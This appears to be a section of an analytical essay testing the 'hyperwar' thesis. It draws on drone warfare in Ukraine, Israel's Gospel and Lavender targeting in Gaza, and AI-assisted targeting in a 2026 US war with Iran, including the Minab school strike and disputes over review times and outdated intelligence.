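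Casualties have still been enormous. Ukraine put Russian losses in October at more than 54,000, or about 1,700 a day, the highest monthly total of the war (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). Re: Russia estimates that more than 400,000 Russians were killed or wounded in 2025 to gain between 4,000 and 5,000 square kilometres, or roughly 100 people per square kilometre. Drones' share of casualties rose from less than 10 per cent in 2022 to as much as 80 per cent in 2025, according to a French study cited in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (The Star, 2026).

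Faster strikes partly explain the slow advance. Suppose 40 vehicles have to cross 20 kilometres of watched ground at 20 kilometres an hour, which takes an hour, and the defender has ten drone crews. If each crew needs 20 minutes per attack, the crews can make 30 attacks in that hour, and if one attack in five destroys a vehicle, the column loses six. If each crew needs only four minutes, the crews can make 150 attacks, and the column loses 30. The attackers' drones are just as fast, but they have fewer targets because the defenders are in cellars and dugouts.

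When both sides strike faster, whoever has to move suffers most. The Institute for the Study of War describes a "kill zone" within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, where drones threaten anyone who shows themselves, and says that neither army has been able to mass troops or heavy equipment near it. Both armies have spread out instead. Russia sends small teams on foot, some of which have got as far as seven kilometres past the notional front line, according to Hill's *Ukraine Update*. Such a team can occupy a basement, but it cannot bring up the fuel, guns and reserves needed to turn a gap into a breakthrough.

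### Where the specialists disagree

Analysts agree that the advance has been slow but disagree about how much drones are to blame. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the war was an evolution of older fighting rather than a revolution. In his view, armies have spent a century learning to survive deadlier weapons by dispersing, digging in and hiding, and results depend more on how well they do this than on the weapons. The same technology was present in September 2022, when Ukraine quickly broke through a thin Russian line near Kharkiv, and in 2023, when its southern offensive stalled against deep minefields and trenches.

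Michael Kofman and Franz-Stefan Gady, who have made repeated research trips to the front, agree with Biddle that technology alone does not explain the result, but they give more weight to numbers and organisation. In the journal Survival in 2024, they argued that Ukraine had struggled to coordinate attacks by more than a few small units at once, and that forces had to gain an advantage in firepower before they could manoeuvre successfully. Re: Russia blames drones much more, arguing that they control the lower airspace so completely that neither side can concentrate forces undetected.

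The casualty record partly supports both views. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia lost 253,000 killed and wounded in 2023, then 430,000 in 2024, when Ukraine began to mass-produce FPV drones. In 2025, when drones caused a larger share of casualties than ever, the total fell slightly to 418,000. So drones may have replaced artillery as much as they added to it, which fits Biddle's view. But the share of casualties who died rose from about 30 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2025. One likely reason is that rescuers cannot cross the kill zone to reach the wounded, and older weapons did not keep that much ground under constant watch.

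Biddle's claim that little had changed was easier to defend in 2023, before most of this happened, than it is now. His argument about dispersal has held up better, because both armies did disperse.

Analysts also disagree about whether movement is returning. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* found in 2025 that Ukrainian troops had begun to develop new ways of combining different arms in an attack. Barros and Stepanenko go further and see a new phase of the war, in which Ukraine has reintroduced limited mechanised attacks. They credit better planning, stronger drone units and a campaign of strikes on targets well behind the front. Hill explains that drone crews need new drones, batteries and food every day, so fewer Russian drones are in the air when Ukraine destroys the lorries and warehouses that supply them.

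If they are right, Ukraine regained some freedom to move by spending months destroying the Russian kill chain, not by deciding faster than Russia during an attack. Self-guiding machines such as the Hornet helped because they were hard to jam, which supports the case for autonomy but is very little evidence about decision speed. The new phase has also been modest so far. Jomini of the West judges it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength, but notes that Ukraine made no gains in the last week of November and that frozen ground will soon make it easier for vehicles to attack.

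### The race to adapt

Russia and Ukraine also compete to adapt their weapons, in a cycle that takes weeks rather than seconds. One side fields a new drone, the other finds a way to jam it or shoot it down, and engineers then change the radio, software or airframe. Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report, that this competition now decides who has the advantage, not faster decisions within an engagement. A brilliant decision helps one unit once, whereas a change that spreads through the whole force helps every unit until the enemy counters it.

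Several recent changes follow this pattern. In 2025 both armies widely used fibre-optic drones to get round jamming. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian developers began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to drones on a large scale in January 2026, extending the drones' range and threatening supply roads that had been relatively safe. Ruzic reports that when Lancet crews complain about range, warheads or communications, the manufacturer responds within weeks.

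The contest over Russia's long-range Shahed drones has taken longer. Over six months in 2026 Ukraine raised the share it shot down from 83 to 91 per cent, partly with cheap interceptor drones, so the share getting through fell by almost half. By late November Russia was launching fewer drones, but more of them had jet engines and a larger share were getting through again. Defenders will probably find ways to counter terminal guidance too. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as one response now that jamming is becoming less effective.

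Adapting to new jamming weeks sooner can matter more than approving strikes seconds faster. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones a week and 60 per cent hit, until new jamming cuts the rate to 20 per cent. If engineers need six weeks to restore the old rate, the force scores 4,800 hits in the twelve weeks after the jamming begins. If they need three weeks, it scores 6,000, a quarter more. Faster approval could match that gain only if the force were losing a fifth of its possible hits because targets escaped while someone was deciding. That may happen in some sectors, but no Ukrainian or Russian figures show it.

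People and factories set the pace of this race. A crew has to notice that its drones are failing, an engineer has to work out why, and a workshop has to alter thousands of drones and deliver them under fire. AI can speed up some of this work, though hardware such as a new antenna still has to be physically delivered to the front. Ukraine's defence ministry has given companies access to about 5 million labelled images from the front so that they don't have to start from nothing when training recognition software, and AI that writes code should shorten the programming. But Clark and his colleagues warn that a military without a quick route from the front to the workshop would think faster and still be held up by the same bottlenecks.

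The strongest naval result of the war also came from adaptation. A small Ukrainian force used data from each attack to keep changing the hulls, explosives and software of its sea drones, and drove Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water. Clark and his colleagues point out that Ukraine had no wonder weapon in this campaign.

### What defenders of the thesis can reply

The Russia-Ukraine war cannot refute the hyperwar thesis, a prediction about machines, because human pilots still do most of the fighting. Bondar found in early 2025 that real autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that drone swarms were still small experiments. Tsvok expects AI systems to merge within three to five years into a single network overseeing the battlefield, which could lead to what he calls a war of operating systems. He told AP that Ukraine needs to decide faster than its enemy, and told Reuters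 that human approval could eventually hold the machines back. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as next year.

This reply is fair, but it is a better defense of the prediction about removing people than of the one about campaigns. Strikes have already become about five times faster, going from 20 minutes to between three and five, and the front did not speed up. Anyone who expects another fivefold gain to speed it up needs to explain why.

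The best explanation is the U.S. Marine Corps' point that only relative speed matters. The fastest Russian and Ukrainian strikes both take about three minutes, so neither side has had a large advantage for long. If one army struck in ten seconds and the other in four minutes, the slower army might lose its drone crews before they could reply, and the faster one could then move. The war doesn't rule this out, but it suggests that such a lead would be brief, because each side has copied or countered most of the other's improvements within months.

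Jamming may also push both armies towards autonomy, whatever they think about speed. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) sees the war accelerating that race. Once thousands of drones can choose targets after losing their links, a commander can let them do so with working links just by changing a setting. Schmidt expects people to move from controlling each shot to general supervision, partly because of jamming and partly because systems with more autonomy will win. He sells such systems, but the mechanism is believable, and it would bring about the middle version of the thesis in a way that Allen and Husain did not describe.

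A long land front may be a poor guide to other kinds of war. Infantry can hide in a cellar for weeks, but ships and aircraft cannot dig in, and losing one matters far more than losing a trench. Air defence over Ukraine already looks closer to what the thesis describes than the ground war does. A Ukrainian air force officer interviewed for Defense One's *'It's drones fighting drones'* (2026) describes people hiding while machines fight one another. The Black Sea campaign gives reason to doubt that decision speed must dominate at sea, but it did not test two large autonomous forces against each other, because Russia's fleet had no such force.

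Future evidence from Ukraine could still show whether the case for autonomy rests on speed or on communications. The most useful comparison would be between crews using the same drone with a working radio link, some confirming each target and others letting the software choose. If the crews that let the software choose hit many more targets because fewer escaped, human approval would be a real handicap. If both groups did equally well until the link was jammed, the case for autonomy would rest on jamming rather than speed. Records of how long officers take to approve strikes, and how many targets escape in the meantime, would provide much the same evidence without an experiment.

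At the level of whole campaigns, the thesis would gain support if an army broke through because its machines kept reassigning drones and reserves before enemy commanders could respond, and lost ground whenever its own commanders insisted on reviewing the orders. It would lose support if most drones on both sides chose their own targets and the front still moved only a few metres a day.

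## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

In Ukraine, neither army stayed faster than the other for long. Israel in Gaza and the United States over Iran were faster from the start, because their opponents had far weaker surveillance, software and aircraft. Both attackers used software to select targets faster, while people still formally approved the strikes. Gaza and Iran are therefore unusually favourable cases for testing the idea that faster target selection wins campaigns.

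### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military uses a system called Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to recommend buildings to attack. It reportedly used another, Lavender, to mark people as suspected militants. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. The second, published in April 2024, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

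The Israeli military has confirmed that Gospel exists. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day, 730 times the earlier rate. The rate of bombing rose much less. By the military's figures, Israel attacked between 5,000 and 6,000 targets in the 51 days of the 2014 Gaza war, or about 110 a day. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, it attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. Some of that fourfold rise must also have come from the government's willingness to bomb far more heavily after Hamas's attack of 7 October.

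According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a few hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and commanders then let officers treat the list much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Officers said the software also marked men who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone, errors that this check would not catch.

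If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on it. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or 26 working days for one officer. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in 37 days, and an intelligence service as large as Israel's could have found that many analysts.

The enemy's speed did not require such short reviews either. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men and alerted officers when one came home. An officer might have had little time between the alert and the strike, but analysts could have settled days earlier whether the man was a militant. The pressure came from superiors who, according to one of Abraham's sources, kept shouting for more targets because the unit had got through the previous ones so quickly.

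The Israeli military rejected much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system in question as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

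Part of this dispute is about words, because a database that combines phone records and addresses can produce a ranked list without anyone calling it a prediction. But the two sides also disagree about whether an analyst really examined the evidence on each person. Israel has not published records of how long reviews took. The officers' accounts are specific, and some officers admitted their own part in what they described, which makes the accounts more credible. Still, six people are too few to show how typical the 20-second reviews were. The military has also said it wants "a complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A high match rate could result from either accurate software or automation bias.

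Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, links the deaths of tens of thousands of civilians in Gaza to people deferring to such software. Deference probably contributed, but Abraham's sources described human decisions that may have mattered more. They said that in the first weeks the military accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and often bombed these men at home. Checking every name carefully would have spared people Lavender had marked wrongly, but not the families of those it had marked correctly.

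Faster targeting did not bring Israel a quick victory in Gaza. The war lasted two years, until a ceasefire in October 2025. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost.

### The first day over Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, and about 13,000 in 38 days. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Maven helped with the first day's attacks, which killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In March Admiral Cooper of Central Command said AI tools let American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

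The first day is poor evidence for that claim. On 2 March General Caine told reporters that the operation was the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning and refinement" against these targets. His briefing, which the Pentagon published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, also mentions strikes on "hundreds of pre-planned targets". Forces had spent the previous 30 days moving into position. Central Command received President Trump's final order at 3:38 p.m. Washington time, and the attack began more than nine and a half hours later.

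A first day on this scale does not require AI. People chose the targets in the 1991 campaign against Iraq, which opened with more than 1,300 sorties, though a sortie is not the same as a target. Some decisions in the Iran war may have been quicker. Caine said that a "trigger event" conducted by Israeli forces, with help from American intelligence, led to the decision to attack in daylight.

Accounts of what the software did that day differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. Air Force Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates, and adds that it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Both accounts are consistent with Caine's if the software mostly retrieved, updated and ranked targets that planners already had on file. In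 that case, it would have saved staff a great deal of work but would not have found 1,000 new targets in a day.

Maven's user count doubled between January and September, which shows how much the armed forces now rely on it, but the count includes people who only look at the map and does not measure how quickly anyone approves a strike. The hunt for mobile launchers after the first day would be a much better test of decision speed, but the Pentagon has not published how long those strikes took from detection to impact, or how many launchers escaped while officers were deciding.

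### Arquilla's three minutes

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, blames many of the campaign's mistakes on what he considers the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. He writes that American and Israeli strikes hit around 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which in theory leaves just under three minutes to analyse each one. He calls this "a terrible rush" for the person who has to give final approval.

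A day has 1,440 minutes, so 500 targets a day does mean one every 2.9 minutes. But this is the average interval between targets, not the time anyone spent on one. A car factory that finishes a car every minute may still take a day to build each of them, because it works on many at once. The two figures are equal only if reviews happen one after another, around the clock. Otherwise, the relationship is:

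targets under review at once = targets per day × days each target spends in review

If each target spends two days in review, a headquarters that approves 500 targets a day has 1,000 under review at any moment. About 31 analysts working eight-hour shifts could give each day's 500 targets half an hour apiece.

American forces also cannot have kept up a rate of 500 targets a day. Over the whole 38 days they averaged 342 a day, or one every 4.2 minutes. O'Connor says the total reached 13,000 at the one-month mark, which would make the average about 430 a day. Arquilla's figure may still be right for the opening weeks. If American forces struck 500 targets a day for two weeks, they needed only 250 a day over the remaining 24 days to reach 13,000.

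Two points support Arquilla. Reviewers also have to examine the targets they reject, so if they rejected half, they had to examine twice as many as they approved. And if one senior officer had to approve every strike, that officer would have had about three minutes for each, however many analysts had prepared the files. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets or how many could approve them, so the time per target is unknown.

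Arquilla also cites a military goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, which he calculates would leave less than four seconds per decision. The Army's version of this goal, in Scarlet Dragon, also counts decisions not to strike, and many people would share the decisions.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault. In July, AP (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation's findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

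Counts of the dead range from 150 to 182. O'Connor gives 156 civilians and Arquilla gives 150 dead, and both figures include 120 children. Bowman and his colleagues reported at least 165 dead in March, and Klare more than 170. A letter from senators to Hegseth and Cooper, published in July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The senators wrote that, if the reports were true, this was the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

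The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security considers a lawful target. The school had opened about ten years earlier, according to Arquilla, but the American data was older. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information also revealed the school.

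Later reports offer two explanations for why nobody corrected the list. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. CNN also reported that nobody ordered a standard intelligence review.

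Both explanations may be true, since the first concerns one building and the second concerns old intelligence in general, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the databases might have brought the analyst's note to someone's attention. A commander who goes ahead despite hearing the warnings needs a reason to stop, such as a rule against attacking any target whose file is more than a year old.

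Accounts also differ on the role of AI. Semafor's sources blame people. O'Connor writes that media reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Arquilla describes the strike as a joint failure, in which the AI used old data and the people in the loop did not check it against recent images. Air Force Times reports that House Democrats have asked whether Maven picked the school. The Pentagon has published no finding that answers the question.

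The evidence that the original mistake came from outdated data is much stronger than the evidence that it came from AI. Central Command reportedly created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency records that did not show the school. If Maven then ranked the site as a naval base, it passed on an error that people had made years before. The ranking may have made the target look more thoroughly checked than it was, but no public record shows this.

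Software might even have prevented the strike. According to Semafor, people would have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one. Under this procedure, software compares the images only after a reviewer becomes suspicious, and a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to be. It would make more sense for software to compare the images for every target and for people to review the ones that had changed.

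The strike is therefore not an example of combat too fast for human decisions. The building did not move, and planners had months to check it. In the 30 days while forces moved into position, two people could have checked about 1,000 targets for half an hour each. The planners had far more time than the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, but nobody used it to look at the right evidence.

An emphasis on speed may still have contributed indirectly by making officials less willing to delay the target list for another check. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make the same kind of error faster. He thought assessing the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that armed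 forces don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

The Pentagon had recently weakened its ability to do this work. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and then dissolved the mission under Hegseth, who made "lethality" a top priority. No one can know whether the center's staff would have caught the error in Minab. The law of war requires all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data showed a failure to take them. Checking the data does seem to have been feasible, since two people could have gone through the whole first day's list in a month.

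### What the bombing achieved

At the 2 March briefing, Hegseth said the war aimed to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure it never had nuclear weapons. He said it was "not a so-called regime-change war". Progress towards these aims is a better measure of success than the number of targets.

The strikes did enormous damage. Caine said they had established local air superiority within 57 hours, and Iran's missile launches fell by 90 per cent in the first week. In April Hegseth announced that American forces had "finished completely destroying Iran's defense-industrial base" and that Iran could no longer build missiles, rockets, launchers or drones.

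That turned out to be wrong. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) cites American officials who estimated in November that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 ballistic missiles left, though the intelligence agencies had low confidence in the figure. A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 missiles a month, about half its prewar rate. Its biggest missile plants were still out of action, so it used parts it had stockpiled or could buy abroad.

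Halving an enemy's missile production is a real military result. Iran would now need at least 20 months to build 1,000 more missiles, instead of about ten. But this falls well short of what Hegseth claimed. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* that the White House has disputed similar findings. In the same article, Western officials said Iran remained well stocked with ballistic and anti-ship missiles, and Russia was reportedly supplying more.

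By July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. This counts against the argument that faster targeting wins wars. Maven could process thousands of targets a day, but the United States was running out of targets while Iran still had missiles to fire. Some of these missiles were presumably underground or well hidden, and they could not be targeted until sensors found them. Striking faster would have exhausted the list sooner without helping to find them.

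Iran also changed how it fought. Its air defences could not stop the bombing, so it put pressure on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet through which much of the Persian Gulf's oil passes. *Iran Update, September 9, 2026* (Bern, 2026) described a concerted Iranian effort to attack American naval forces more aggressively. Iran has also launched sea drones to lay mines, and American forces destroyed two of them in the week before 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran can disrupt the strait without making decisions faster than the United States, by attacking often enough to make shipowners afraid of sending tankers through.

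The war remains unresolved. Killing Khamenei, the supreme leader, on the first day did not bring down the government, and his son now leads the country. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme was still open and that the war was draining American munitions and political support. Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections on 3 November.

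On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. More tankers had come under attack. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels. It had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy enough that he needs neither a peace deal nor more bombing, although he also said that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

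Critics think the Pentagon measured the wrong thing. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the targeting systems maximise the number of strikes and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla considers the war another failure of strategic air power, the attempt to defeat a country mainly by bombing it.

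Feldstein's criticism is more convincing than Arquilla's, because it could be right even if the bombing achieved something. Arquilla's verdict is fair if the aim was to make Iran accept American terms, but too harsh if the aim was to reduce the number of missiles Iran could fire. The outcome also does not prove that speed was useless, since a slower campaign might have let Iran disperse more launchers and kill more people in the first week.

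Neither campaign can test Lacey's prediction that a force with people in or on the loop will lose to one without them, because neither Hamas nor Iran had a comparable targeting system. But in both wars, a large advantage in speed was not enough to win. Hamas kept recruiting, and Iran kept some of its missiles and found a way to hurt its opponents that did not depend on speed. The United States and Iran are now waiting to see which of them can endure a half-closed strait for longer, and Trump has said that the escorts can continue for as long as necessary.
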